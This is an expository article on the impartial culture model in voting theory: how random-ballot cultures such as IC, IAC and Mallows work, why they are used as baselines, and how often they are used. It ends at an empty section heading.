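# The impartial culture model: uniform random ballots as a baseline in experiments on voting

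## Elections, rankings and majority winners

The impartial culture model generates artificial elections by drawing each voter's ranking of the candidates at random, with every possible order equally likely. Researchers use these elections in voting theory, the study of methods for turning many people's preferences into one decision. They measure, for instance, how often a voting rule ends in a tie, or how often no candidate would beat each of the others in a one-on-one majority vote, a possibility discovered in the eighteenth century.

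### Rankings and profiles

Zwicker (2016), in *Introduction to the Theory of Voting*, begins with a society that must choose one of finitely many options, such as candidates for mayor or different sums to spend on a new firehouse. The word "candidate" covers any such option. An election has m candidates and n voters, and each voter casts a *ranking*, a strict order of all the candidates from most to least preferred, with no ties. A voter who ranks A over B and B over C also ranks A over C.

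Three candidates can be ranked in six ways: ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA, where ABC means "A over B over C". In general, m candidates can be ranked in m! ways (m factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to m), which is 24 for four candidates and 3,628,800 for ten.

The *profile* lists all n rankings and records which voter cast each one. What Zwicker calls a voting situation records only the number of voters behind each ranking. Most voting rules give the same result either way, so theorists often use the two terms interchangeably. The difference matters for random elections, because drawing a profile at random is not the same as drawing a voting situation at random.

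### Four ways of choosing a winner

Under *plurality*, the candidate with the most first places wins, and the rest of each ranking has no effect. The *Borda* rule, from Jean-Charles de Borda in the eighteenth century, uses the whole ranking. A candidate gets m − 1 points for each first place, m − 2 for each second place, and so on down to 0 for each last place, and the highest total wins.

Other methods compare the candidates two at a time. Candidate A beats B head to head if more voters rank A above B than B above A, and the difference between the two counts is A's *margin* over B. Under the *Copeland* rule, a candidate's score is their head-to-head wins minus their losses, and the highest score wins. A candidate who beats every other candidate head to head is the *Condorcet winner*, named after the Marquis de Condorcet. Some profiles have no Condorcet winner, so electing the Condorcet winner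 is not a complete voting rule.

Here is a small profile to try them on.

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | B | A |

Each candidate has one first place, so plurality gives a three-way tie. Under Borda, A gets 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 points, B gets 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 and C gets 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, so B wins. Head to head, voters 2 and 3 prefer B to A, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. B wins both of its contests, so it is the Condorcet winner. The Copeland scores are 2 for B, 0 for C and −2 for A.

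With more voters the methods can contradict each other outright. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* works through an election with 21 voters and four candidates:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | ABCD |
| 5 | ACBD |
| 7 | BDCA |
| 6 | CBDA |

A wins under plurality with 8 first places, although the other 13 voters all rank A last. B wins under Borda with 44 points, against 38 for C, 24 for A and 20 for D. C beats A by 13 votes to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7, so C is the Condorcet winner and also wins under Copeland.

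Borda and Condorcet disagreed about whether B or C should win, and theorists still do. The main issue is whether the size of a victory should count. C beats B by a single vote, while all 21 voters prefer B to D. A count of head-to-head wins treats these two victories equally, but Borda totals take their margins into account.

### When every candidate loses to another

Go back to the three-voter profile and change one ballot as little as possible: voter 3 moves A up one place, from CBA to CAB. The *swap distance* between two rankings is the number of candidate pairs that they order differently, so CBA and CAB, which disagree only about A and B, are at distance 1, while ABC and CBA disagree about all three pairs and are at distance 3. (The same number counts how many exchanges of neighbouring candidates it takes to turn one ranking into the other.) The profile is now this:

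| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B. Voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C. Voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Every candidate loses to another by two votes to one, so there is no Condorcet winner. This is a *majority cycle*, also known as Condorcet's paradox, and it occurs even though each voter's ranking is consistent. The other three methods all produce a three-way tie, since every candidate has one first place, 3 Borda points and a Copeland score of 0.

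The construction also works with more than three candidates, and the majorities in a cycle can be large. Zwicker extends it to ten voters and ten candidates. Each voter's ranking is the previous voter's with the bottom candidate moved to the top and everyone else moved down one place. Whichever candidate takes office, 90% of the voters would prefer the same replacement, and after the replacement a different 90% would want to replace the newcomer.

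### Treating voters alike and candidates alike

A voting rule is *anonymous* if the result stays the same when two voters exchange ballots. It is *neutral* if renaming the candidates on every ballot renames the winner in the same way. Plurality, Borda and Copeland satisfy both requirements. A dictatorship, in which one designated voter's first choice always wins, is not anonymous. French electoral law is not neutral, because it settles ties in favour of the older candidate.

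Together, anonymity and neutrality make ties unavoidable, even though both seem like minimal fairness requirements. Suppose that an anonymous and neutral rule elected A alone in the cyclic profile above. If we rename the candidates on every ballot, A to B, B to C and C to A, neutrality requires that B now win. But the renaming turns ABC into BCA, BCA into CAB and CAB into ABC, so the profile contains the same three ballots, cast by different voters, and anonymity requires that A still win. This contradiction rules out A alone, and the same argument rules out B alone, C alone and any pair, which leaves a tie among all three.

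Hervé Moulin proved a general version in 1983, which Zwicker presents. It adds one mild condition, that a rule never elects a candidate when every voter prefers the same rival. If n is divisible by a whole number from 2 to m, no anonymous and neutral rule that meets this condition can always name a single winner. With three candidates, the result applies to every electorate whose size is a multiple of 2 or 3.

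### Why researchers simulate elections

Condorcet's three ballots prove that majority cycles can occur, but they don't show how often. Most results in voting theory leave the same question open. Zwicker notes that there is a substantial literature on calculating the probability that a Condorcet winner exists, or the *Condorcet efficiency* of a rule, which is the probability that the rule elects the Condorcet winner given that there is one.

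Theoretical results in computer science can also leave open what happens in typical elections. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (2015), a study of assemblies that vote on proposals in sequence, presented fast algorithms for agenda control problems, in which someone tries to make a chosen proposal win by setting the order of the votes. The algorithms alone did not show how many proposals could typically win this way, so the researchers ran them on recorded preferences. Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing a Map of Elections*, give the example of a committee election rule whose winners are computationally hard to find in the worst case. Someone who wants to use that rule needs to know how long the computation takes on elections of a realistic size, which worst-case theory does not establish.

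Researchers can check every profile in a very small election. With three voters and three candidates, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. With ten of each, there are about 4 × 10^65, which is too many to check, and many experiments on committee elections use 100 of each.

Recorded elections are the obvious alternative to random ballots, but there are not many, and most have few candidates. The standard collection is PrefLib, an online library of preference data that Nicholas Mattei and Toby Walsh started in 2013. When *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* used it, PrefLib held 314 profiles in which every voter had ranked every candidate, and 208 of those had only three or four candidates. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (Boehmer and Schaar, 2022) counted 701 elections in PrefLib, of which only 165 had ten or more candidates and not too many ties. Of those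 165, none with more than five voters had over 50 candidates.

Boehmer and Schaar added 7,582 elections, many of them large, and PrefLib now includes their data. To find so many, they had to define "election" broadly. In their Tour de France data, the riders are the candidates and each stage is a voter that ranks them by finishing time. In their music data, the songs are the candidates and the daily charts are the ballots. These real data are useful for testing algorithms but are weaker evidence about how people vote in political elections, and Boehmer and Schaar concede that some readers will see this as a drawback.

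Most researchers generate the elections they use for experiments. *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2024) examined papers from three large artificial-intelligence conferences, where much of the computational work on voting appears. Of the 130 papers that ran experiments on ranked ballots, 62.3% used only artificial data.

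In almost every experiment, the researcher fixes m and n, has a computer draw many random profiles, and checks each one for the event of interest, such as a cycle, a tie or a disagreement between two rules. The share of profiles with the event estimates its probability.

To generate random profiles, a computer needs a probability distribution over them, which voting theorists call a *statistical culture*. Calculations on paper need one too. In *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, Harrison-Trainor (2020) has to assume a distribution of ballots because the probability of a cycle is undefined without one.

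The choice of culture can determine whether an experiment finds majority cycles. If a culture places voters and candidates at random points on a line, and each voter ranks the candidates by how close they are, a majority cycle is impossible, however many voters there are. Cycles do occur under a culture that allows all rankings. A finding that cycles are rare or common therefore partly reflects the culture used, if it is based on only one.

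*Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes* (2026) compared real elections from PrefLib with artificial ones from several well-known cultures and found that a sizeable group of the real elections resembled none of the artificial ones. Even so, about half of the conference papers with ranked ballots used only one source of data, according to Szufa and colleagues.

Some cultures have a central ranking and make a ballot less likely the farther it is from that ranking in swap distance. Others start from points in space, as in the left-to-right example, or let earlier ballots raise the chance of similar later ones. All of these require choosing how tightly the voters cluster or how the points are spread. The simplest culture, the impartial culture, requires no such choices. With three candidates, one can simulate it by writing one of the six rankings on each face of a die and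 rolling once for each voter's ballot.

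## The impartial culture and the models it is confused with

The impartial culture (IC) assumes that, in an election with m candidates and n voters, each voter is equally likely to cast any of the m! possible rankings, independently of the other voters. With three candidates, this is like each voter rolling a fair die with a different ranking on each face. Every profile therefore has probability 1/(m!)^n, which is 1/216 for three voters and three candidates. Conversely, if all profiles are equally likely, the ballots must be uniform and independent. Eğecioğlu and Giritligil use both descriptions in *The Impartial, Anonymous, and Neutral Culture Model*.

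The impartial culture model requires both that each voter is equally likely to have any ranking and that voters' rankings are independent. If a computer draws one ranking uniformly at random and gives it to all n voters, each voter is equally likely to have any ranking, but every election is unanimous.

Under IC, every ranking is equally likely, but the ballots drawn need not be evenly spread across the rankings. With three candidates and six voters, the probability that each of the six rankings occurs exactly once is 6!/6^6, or about 1.5%. Otherwise, at least one ranking is missing and another occurs more than once.

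### Two ways to draw the ballots

The direct way to sample from the impartial culture is to shuffle the candidates once for each voter. The computer picks one of the m candidates at random for first place, one of the remaining m − 1 for second place, and so on, so each ranking has probability 1/m × 1/(m − 1) × … × 1 = 1/m!. The Python library prefsampling, which Boehmer and colleagues released with their guide to experiments, uses this method.

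In the other method, each voter gives every candidate an independent random number between 0 and 1 and ranks the candidates from the smallest number to the largest. Ties have probability zero, and every order is equally likely because all the numbers come from the same distribution. Pittel (2025), in *On Likelihood of a Condorcet Winner*, points out that any other continuous distribution would work, since only the order of the numbers matters.

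Producing ballots by sorting numbers is useful in proofs. Once we fix the numbers that the voters gave to A, the contest between A and B depends only on B's numbers, and the contest between A and C only on C's. The contests are then independent, so the probability that A wins all of them is much easier to calculate. Pittel takes this idea from the mathematician Lisa Sauermann. Replacing each number x by 1 − x also reverses every ballot without changing the distribution, so a candidate who beats all the others head to head is exactly as likely to exist as one who loses to all the others.

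The numbers can also represent grades. In *A Note on Data Simulations for Voting by Evaluation*, Rolland, Aubin and colleagues (2021) generate artificial grades to test voting rules that use them. Their simplest model draws every grade uniformly between 0 and 1, and ranking the candidates by grade then gives IC. The rankings no longer follow IC if some candidates tend to get higher grades than others. They also propose models of that kind, because real voters rarely treat all the candidates alike.

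### What one random ballot looks like

If we put candidate A in a particular position, the other candidates can fill the remaining positions in (m − 1)! ways. A therefore has probability (m − 1)!/m! = 1/m of being in each position. Under the Borda rule, A gets (m − 1)/2 points per ballot on average.

Swapping any two candidates A and B turns each ranking with A ahead into one with B ahead, so exactly half of all rankings place A above B. Under the impartial culture, two voters disagree about any pair with probability 1/2, so the average swap distance between their ballots is half the maximum. With ten candidates, that is 22.5 out of 45 pairs.

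Comparisons within one ballot are not all independent, however. Harrison-Trainor records a comparison as +1 if the voter prefers the first candidate and −1 if the voter prefers the second. For three candidates, the six equally likely ballots are these:

| Ranking | A against B | A against C | B against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| ACB | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| BAC | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| BCA | −1 | −1 | +1 |
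| CAB | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| CBA | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each column averages 0 and has variance 1, so the correlation between two columns is the average of their products. The product of the first two columns is +1 in four rows and −1 in two, which gives a correlation of 1/3. The product of the first and third columns is +1 in only two rows, which gives −1/3. The sign depends only on the direction of the comparisons, so writing "B against A" in the first column would make the second figure +1/3. Harrison-Trainor proves that these values hold for any number of candidates, and that comparisons with no candidate in common, such as A against B and C against D, are independent.

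A voter who prefers A to B also prefers A to C with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2. This is because if A's random score is smaller than B's, it is probably small, and so probably smaller than C's as well.

A's margin over B in the whole election is the sum of the n voters' entries in the first column, and since the voters are independent, A's margins over B and over C also have correlation 1/3. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari prove in *Condorcet Winner Probabilities* that when n is large, A's margins over its m − 1 rivals have an approximately joint normal distribution in which every pair has this correlation. The probability of a Condorcet winner in large electorates follows from that distribution.

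A "culture of indifference" is any culture in which every pair of candidates is tied in expectation, though some writers use the term as another name for IC. Suppose each voter independently picks ABC or CBA with probability 1/2 each. Every pair is tied in expectation, as under IC, but B is always second, and a voter who prefers A to B always prefers A to C, so the correlation between these two preferences is 1 instead of the 1/3 under IC.

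### Leaving out the voters' names

Alongside IC, researchers most often use the *impartial anonymous culture* (IAC), a model that dates from the 1970s. IAC makes every voting situation (the number of voters with each ranking) equally likely, whereas IC makes every profile equally likely.

An example with two voters and three candidates shows how IC differs from IAC. There are 6 × 6 = 36 profiles, and in six of them the ballots are identical, so under IC the voters agree completely with probability 1/6. There are only 21 voting situations: six in which both voters have the same ranking, and 15 in which their rankings differ. Under IAC, the voters agree completely with probability 6/21 = 2/7. The two profiles "ABC, CBA" and "CBA, ABC" are a single voting situation, so that situation is twice as likely as a unanimous one under IC, whereas the two are equally likely under IAC.

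For n voters and m candidates, the number of voting situations is the binomial coefficient C(n + m! − 1, n). *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* (2015) describes an IAC election as a multiset, a collection in which repetition matters and order does not. Eğecioğlu and Giritligil compare IC to Maxwell–Boltzmann statistics in physics, which treat particles as distinguishable, and IAC to Bose–Einstein statistics, which treat them as indistinguishable.

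With two candidates and 100 voters, IAC gives every split from 100–0 to 0–100 the same probability, 1/101, so a unanimous vote for A is as likely as a tie. Under IC, a tie has a probability of about 8%, and a unanimous vote for A has a probability of 1/2^100, which is less than one in 10^30.

IAC is equivalent to a two-step process. The first step draws the shares of the m! rankings at random, with every possible division equally likely. Each voter then independently draws a ranking according to those shares. Because all the ballots depend on the same shares, they are not independent of each other. As n grows, the proportion of ballots with each ranking approaches 1/m! under IC, but under IAC it approaches the share drawn in the first step.

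With few candidates, the models therefore do not converge as the number of voters grows. In large three-candidate elections, the probability that there is no Condorcet winner is 6.25% under IAC, according to *The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections* (2024), and about 8.8% under IC. Researchers who study three-candidate elections often report results under both models. For example, McCune and Wilson's *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?* (2026) calculates exact probabilities under each model for instant runoff voting, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those ballots until someone has a majority.

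IC and impartial anonymous culture (IAC) become more alike as the number of candidates grows. With 100 candidates there are about 9 × 10^157 rankings, so 100 voters almost certainly cast 100 different ballots under either model. With n voters, every voting situation without repeated ballots corresponds to n! profiles, so IC, like IAC, makes all these situations equally likely. For this reason, Szufa and colleagues include only IC in their main experiments, which use 100 candidates.

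### Leaving out the candidates' names

Eğecioğlu and Giritligil's *impartial, anonymous and neutral culture* (IANC) ignores the candidates' names as well as the voters'. It puts two profiles in the same class if renaming the voters and the candidates can turn one into the other, and it gives every class the same probability.

With two voters and three candidates there are five classes. Eğecioğlu's *Uniform Generation of Anonymous and Neutral Preference Profiles for Social Choice Rules* derives a general formula for the number of classes. The table lists the classes with their probabilities under each model.

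| Places on which the two ballots agree | Example | IC | IAC | IANC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | ABC, ABC | 1/6 | 2/7 | 1/5 |
| First only | ABC, ACB | 1/6 | 1/7 | 1/5 |
| Last only | ABC, BAC | 1/6 | 1/7 | 1/5 |
| Middle only (opposite rankings) | ABC, CBA | 1/6 | 1/7 | 1/5 |
| None | ABC, BCA | 1/3 | 2/7 | 1/5 |

Some voting situations stay the same under some renamings of the candidates, so the number of classes cannot be found by dividing the 21 situations by the six ways to name three candidates, which would give 3.5. For example, if A and B exchange names, the ballots ABC and BAC become BAC and ABC, the same pair as before.

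The unequal sizes of the classes also make IANC harder to simulate, since drawing a profile uniformly would favour the large classes. Eğecioğlu's program first picks a type of renaming, then draws uniformly from the profiles that a renaming of that type leaves unchanged. It sets the probabilities in the first step so that every class is equally likely. Even with five candidates and 20 voters, there are about 5.9 × 10^21 classes.

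The argument for IANC is that if an anonymous and neutral voting rule violates some requirement at one profile, it violates it at every profile in the same class. Eğecioğlu and Giritligil conclude that drawing profiles instead of classes can bias a comparison for or against some rules. But if voters fill in their ballots independently, the larger classes will occur more often, so IANC is better suited to surveying the kinds of election that are possible than to estimating how often each kind happens.

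### Equal chances over a different set

Several other models also make all ballots equally likely, but over a different set of ballots.

One model confused with the impartial culture (IC) draws ballots uniformly from weak orders, which are rankings that allow ties. Three candidates have 13 weak orders: six without ties, six with one tied pair, and one with all three tied. Maassen and Bezembinder's *Generating random weak orders and the probability of a Condorcet winner* gives an algorithm for drawing uniformly from them. The share of weak orders that contain a tie grows quickly as candidates are added, and with ten candidates it exceeds 96%. Some definitions of IC cover both versions, so a reader has to check which one a study used.

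Other models allow only some rankings. Rankings are *single-peaked* if the candidates can be placed along a line, such as a left-to-right political spectrum, so that each voter likes candidates less and less moving away from the voter's favourite in either direction. If the order on the line is A, B, C, the single-peaked rankings are ABC, BAC, BCA and CBA. Toby Walsh introduced a method that gives each of them probability 1/4. Researchers sometimes call this "impartial culture over single-peaked votes", according to Stanisław Szufa's doctoral thesis, *Map of Elections* (2024). Vincent Conitzer's method for the same rankings draws the favourite uniformly, then repeatedly adds the next candidate on the left or right by a coin toss. It gives ABC and CBA probability 1/3 each, and BAC and BCA 1/6 each.

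The two methods differ more as the number of candidates grows. With ten candidates, the leftmost one is a given voter's favourite with probability 1/10 under Conitzer's method and 1/512 under Walsh's. Walsh's method is closer to IC because it makes all permitted rankings equally likely. Both methods always produce single-peaked elections, whereas IC does so only by chance. With three candidates, an election is single-peaked for some order along the line exactly when at least one candidate is never ranked last. Under IC, the probability of this is about 5% with ten voters and below 0.1% with 20.

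A third variant enlarges the set of possible ballots by having each voter decide every pair of candidates with a fair coin. Each candidate still beats each other candidate with probability 1/2, but the result may not be a ranking. With three candidates, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. With four, only 24 of the 64 outcomes are rankings, and with ten, about one in ten million is. Discarding every outcome that isn't a ranking and flipping all the coins again produces IC, since each ranking matches exactly one outcome. Before this filtering, all the comparisons are independent, so the correlation of 1/3 comes entirely from requiring each voter to be consistent.

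Researchers also flip a coin for the majority result between each pair of candidates, without drawing any ballots. *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* (2018) calls this the uniform random model. A tournament is a record of which candidate in each pair beats the other. The paper reports that many common methods for picking the best candidates from a tournament almost never exclude anyone when a large tournament is generated by coin flips. It describes the model as unrealistic and also discusses a more general one, in which a weaker candidate beats a stronger one with some probability p (the uniform random model is the case p = 1/2).

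Voters with ordinary rankings can produce the same tournaments as coin flips. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) checked more than eight million coin-flip tournaments with 12 candidates, and five such voters were enough to produce every one. Coin flips and IC differ in how often each tournament occurs. With three candidates, coin flips give a majority cycle with probability 1/4, nearly three times the probability under IC with a large electorate.

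"Random ballot" is a voting rule rather than a model of voters' rankings. Voters cast whatever ballots they like, an official draws one at random, and its first choice wins. In the 21-voter election discussed earlier, this rule elects A with probability 8/21, B with 7/21 and C with 6/21, and it never elects D. The rule picks a winner at random from the rankings voters submit, whereas IC generates the rankings themselves at random, and the researcher can then apply any voting rule to them.

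### The Mallows and urn models

IC is also a special case of two families of cultures, each with a parameter that controls how similar the ballots are.

The *Mallows model* starts from a central ranking and gives every ranking a probability proportional to φ^d, where d is its swap distance from the centre and φ is a dispersion parameter between 0 and 1. With ABC as the central ranking and φ = 1/2, the weights are 1 for ABC, 1/2 each for ACB and BAC, 1/4 each for BCA and CAB, and 1/8 for CBA. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 8/21, 4/21, 4/21, 2/21, 2/21 and 1/21. At φ = 0, every voter casts the central ranking. At φ = 1, all the weights are equal and the model is IC.

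Experimenters usually draw the central ranking uniformly at random for each election. Each voter, considered alone, is then equally likely to have any ranking, whatever the value of φ. But the ballots are independent only at φ = 1, because otherwise they cluster around the same unknown centre. The degree of clustering at a given φ also depends on the number of candidates, which is why some researchers use a normalised parameter. Boehmer and colleagues warn that some papers instead make the probability proportional to e^(−φd), so that φ = 0 gives IC.

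The *urn model*, or Pólya–Eggenberger model, makes later ballots resemble earlier ones. An imaginary urn starts with one copy of each of the m! rankings. For each voter, the computer draws a ranking, records it as the ballot, and returns it with α · m! extra copies, where α is the *contagion* parameter. If α = 0, the urn never changes and the model is IC. As α grows, the probability that every voter repeats the first ballot approaches 1.

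IAC is the case α = 1/m!, in which each draw adds one extra copy of the ranking drawn. For two voters and three candidates, the urn holds seven rankings at the second draw, and two of them are copies of the first voter's, so the two voters agree with probability 2/7, as found above. In general, suppose that the rankings occur n1, n2, … times among the n ballots. Each sequence of ballots with these counts has probability n1! · n2! ⋯ divided by m!(m! + 1) ⋯ (m! + n − 1), and there are n!/(n1! · n2! ⋯) such sequences. Multiplying the probability by the number of sequences cancels the factorials that depend on the counts, so all voting situations are equally likely.

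There are two conventions for α, and confusing them has large effects. In *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting* (2021), α is the number of extra copies added at each step, so IAC is at α = 1. In the convention used here, α = 1 adds m! copies at each step. *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes* gives the probability that the second ballot then repeats the first as 1/2, though the exact value is 1/2 + 1/(2 · m!) because the urn also holds the original copy. With ten candidates and one extra copy, the probability of a repeat is about one in 1.8 million. Both conventions appear in the prefsampling library, whose documentation page *Impartial Cultures* says that it samples IAC with α = 1, while the code sets α to 1/m!.

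### Approval ballots

On an approval ballot, a voter marks any number of candidates as acceptable instead of ranking them. The standard random model is *p-impartial culture*, in which every voter approves each candidate independently with probability p. A particular ballot that approves k of the m candidates has probability p^k × (1 − p)^(m − k).

The literal analogue of IC is p = 1/2, the only value at which all 2^m possible ballots are equally likely. With 100 candidates, the average voter then approves 50, and more than 99% of voters approve between 35 and 65. Boehmer and colleagues consider smaller values more realistic, especially for many candidates, based on records of participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on which local projects a city should fund and typically approve only a small share of them. Values such as 0.1 and 0.15 are more common in the papers they surveyed, although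 some use 1/2.

The name "impartial culture" is therefore less precise for approval ballots than for rankings. For rankings, m and n determine the distribution, but p-impartial culture also depends on p, which may differ between studies. Some studies also change the model. One variant gives each voter a personal approval probability, and another draws a number of approvals between two and five, then a set of that many candidates.

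## Why uniform random ballots became the standard baseline

The impartial culture (IC) began as a way of counting possible elections. The French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud (1952), in *Theories of the General Interest and the Logical Problem of Aggregation*, wanted to know how rare majority cycles are. He thought records of real assemblies could supply only isolated examples, with no valid indication of frequency, so he worked out what proportion of all possible profiles contain a cycle.

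In June 1952, the economist Kenneth Arrow lectured in Paris on his recent proof that no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Monjardet recounts in *Liminary on Guilbaud's 1952 paper* that a French journal published the lecture and Guilbaud's article in the same issue.

### Guilbaud's count

Guilbaud started with the 216 profiles for three voters and three candidates. If at least two voters have the same ranking, a majority shares that ranking and there is no cycle. If all three rankings differ, a cycle occurs only when they are ABC, BCA and CAB, or CBA, ACB and BAC. Each of these two sets can be assigned to the three voters in six ways, so 12 of the 216 profiles are cyclic.

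Guilbaud repeated the calculation for larger electorates:

| Voters | Share of profiles with a cycle |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% |
| 5 | 7.0% |
| 9 | 7.8% |
| 25 | 8.4% |
| Limit for very large electorates | 8.77% |

The exact limit is 1 − (3/π) · arccos(1/√3). He gave no derivation and wrote only that one finds it by the usual means, which Monjardet calls "rather puzzling". English-speaking theorists still cited the 83-page article mainly for this formula, although it covers much else.

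Giving every profile equal weight is equivalent to rolling a die for each ballot, but Guilbaud did not claim that voters choose at random. He remarked in a footnote that statisticians' talk of dice shocks outsiders, who suspect hidden intentions, and that one can simply compare the number of cyclic cases with the total. Elsewhere in the article, he criticised as unrealistic the assumption in eighteenth-century jury models that jurors err independently of one another.

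He also wrote that if cycles occurred much more often than one time in ten over a long run of real decisions, it would be reasonable to look for a specific cause. This use of equal probabilities as a point of comparison is still the most common defence of the model.

Economists and political scientists took up the calculation in the 1960s, some of them using computers. Researchers now use the same random ballots to study questions unrelated to cycles, such as how long an algorithm takes to run or how easily a group of voters can manipulate a result.

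### How many researchers use it

The best figures on current practice come from the guide to experiments by Boehmer and colleagues. They downloaded the papers from three large artificial-intelligence conferences (AAAI, IJCAI and AAMAS) for 2010 to 2023, plus IJCAI 2009. A program kept every paper that used both a word about elections ("election", "vote" or "ballot") and a word about experiments ("experiment", "simulation" or "empirical") on at least two pages. The researchers then read the remaining papers and discarded those that had no relevant experiments or considered only two candidates. Of the 846 papers at IJCAI 2023, for example, 41 passed the keyword search and seven remained after the researchers read them.

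This left 163 papers, of which 130 had experiments on ranked ballots. A 2025 version by Boehmer and colleagues adds the 2024 conferences, bringing the totals to 179 and 140. The table gives the share of ranked-ballot papers that used each source of ballots. Most rows overlap because many papers used several sources.

| Source of ballots | Papers to 2023 | Papers to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | 54.6% | 55% |
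| Mallows model | 28.5% | 30% |
| Random points in space | 20% | 23.6% |
| Urn model | 15.3% | 15.7% |
| Single-peaked models | 9.2% | 10% |
| Impartial culture and nothing else | 16.2% | 15.7% |
| Recorded elections and nothing else | 13.8% | 14.3% |

IC is almost twice as common as the next most common model, and its share has barely changed, from 71 of 130 papers in the earlier version to 77 of 140 in the later one. Boehmer and colleagues find it "a bit worrisome" that roughly one paper in six relied on IC alone.

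Researchers also use IC where other models seem more suitable. In some experiments, a few sources rank many candidates and the aim is to recover a correct ranking, as when combining the results of several search engines. The Mallows model is a natural choice here because it starts from a correct ranking and adds errors, whereas IC has no correct ranking to recover. Yet Boehmer and colleagues found that papers on such experiments used IC even more often than other papers did, and rarely used Mallows.

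Researchers use IC less where recorded data are plentiful. For approval ballots, they can use Pabulib, a large public collection of participatory budgeting votes. In the 2025 version, 61.9% of the papers on approval ballots used recorded elections. A shortage of recorded rankings is therefore probably one reason IC is popular.

The survey covers only artificial intelligence conferences, so its percentages may not hold for economics or political science. Theorists in other fields still use the model, as Pittel did in 2025 and McCune and Wilson did in 2026.

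### Four arguments for the baseline

IC has no parameters to choose. Once m and n are fixed, every experiment that uses IC draws from the same distribution, and Boehmer and colleagues say this is why so many researchers compare their results against it. The other popular models do have parameters to choose. For example, experimenters who use the Mallows model have set its dispersion parameter φ to 0.5, to 0.8, to a series of evenly spaced values, or to a value drawn at random for each election.

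A fixed φ also clusters the ballots more tightly as candidates are added. At φ = 0.5, a ballot's average swap distance from the central ranking is 60% of the IC value with three candidates, 32% with ten and 4% with 100. Adding candidates without adjusting φ therefore turns a fairly divided electorate into a nearly unanimous one. Under IC, the average distance stays at half of all candidate pairs.

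But researchers also choose m and n, and their choices vary widely. The surveyed experiments range from small groups, such as one choosing a restaurant, to political elections with thousands of voters, while studies of committee elections typically use between 100 and 500 candidates and as many voters. Guilbaud's own figures rise from 5.6% to almost 8.8% as the number of voters grows. Results under IC are directly comparable only if the elections are the same size, which is easy to arrange if researchers report the sizes they used.

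**IC favours no candidate and presumes no knowledge of the voters.** If we know nothing about an electorate, it seems natural to treat all possibilities as equally likely. The trouble is that there are several ways to list the possibilities. Here is Guilbaud's smallest case under IC, the impartial anonymous culture (IAC) and the version that also ignores the candidates' names (IANC):

| What is equally likely | Number of cases | Cyclic cases | Probability of a cycle |
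|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles (IC) | 216 | 12 | 5.6% |
| Voting situations (IAC) | 56 | 2 | 3.6% |
| Classes without any names (IANC) | 10 | 1 | 10% |

All three models are "uniform", but the largest probability is almost three times the smallest. If we know nothing about the voters, we have no reason to prefer one model to another. The usual argument for the model in the first row is that real voters fill in their ballots separately, but this is an assumption about how people vote.

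Impartial culture (IC) treats all candidates alike, but so do other models, such as a Mallows model whose central ranking is drawn at random. IC differs by also assuming that the ballots are independent and uniform, which is a strong assumption. Under IC, with two candidates and 10,000 voters, each candidate gets between 49% and 51% of the vote in about 95% of elections. Someone who knew nothing about the voters would have no grounds for such a confident prediction.

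**IC can serve as a null model.** In statistics, a null model describes what the data would look like if some effect were absent, so departures from it are evidence of the effect. IC describes an electorate with no common opinions, factions or popular candidates. If a real electorate produces different results, something must be structuring its preferences.

The weakness of this argument is that real electorates almost never look like IC, so rejecting IC teaches us little. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) used surveys from 253 national elections to test whether respondents were equally likely to put a given party or candidate in each position. They rejected this hypothesis for 1,422 of 1,429 parties and candidates. The surveys had about 1,730 respondents on average, enough to detect even modest departures from uniformity.

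Passing the test would not establish IC, either. In Condorcet's three-ballot cycle, for example, every candidate is in every position equally often.

IC is more useful as a null model when researchers measure how far real data depart from it. Barbaro and Kurella examined 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates. Guilbaud's limit implies about 710 cycles among them under IC, but the surveys contained five. The comparison is rough because respondents could rate two parties equally, which IC does not allow, but this hardly explains a difference of that size. When Guilbaud suggested looking for causes, he had in mind cycles that were more common than the baseline, but real cycles are much rarer.

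IC makes exact calculation possible. Every profile is equally likely, so the probability of an event is the share of profiles in which it occurs. Guilbaud's limit is an early example of an exact result. Exact values can also reveal mistakes in simulation programs. A correct simulation of 10,000 elections with three voters and three candidates should find about 556 cycles, and between about 510 and 600 in 95% of runs.

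Brandt, Geist and Strobel (2016), in *Analyzing the Practical Relevance of Voting Paradoxes*, compared calculation with simulation for the Condorcet loser paradox, in which a voting rule elects a candidate who loses to every other candidate head to head. They obtained the first exact results for four candidates, and their simulations matched those results almost perfectly.

Other models besides IC also permit exact calculations. Brandt and colleagues used Ehrhart theory, which counts the points with whole-number coordinates inside a geometric shape. It suits IAC because a voting situation is a list of whole numbers. Computers have also made exact formulas less necessary than they were in 1952. Ease of calculation is no evidence that a probability applies to real voters.

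### What recorded elections look like

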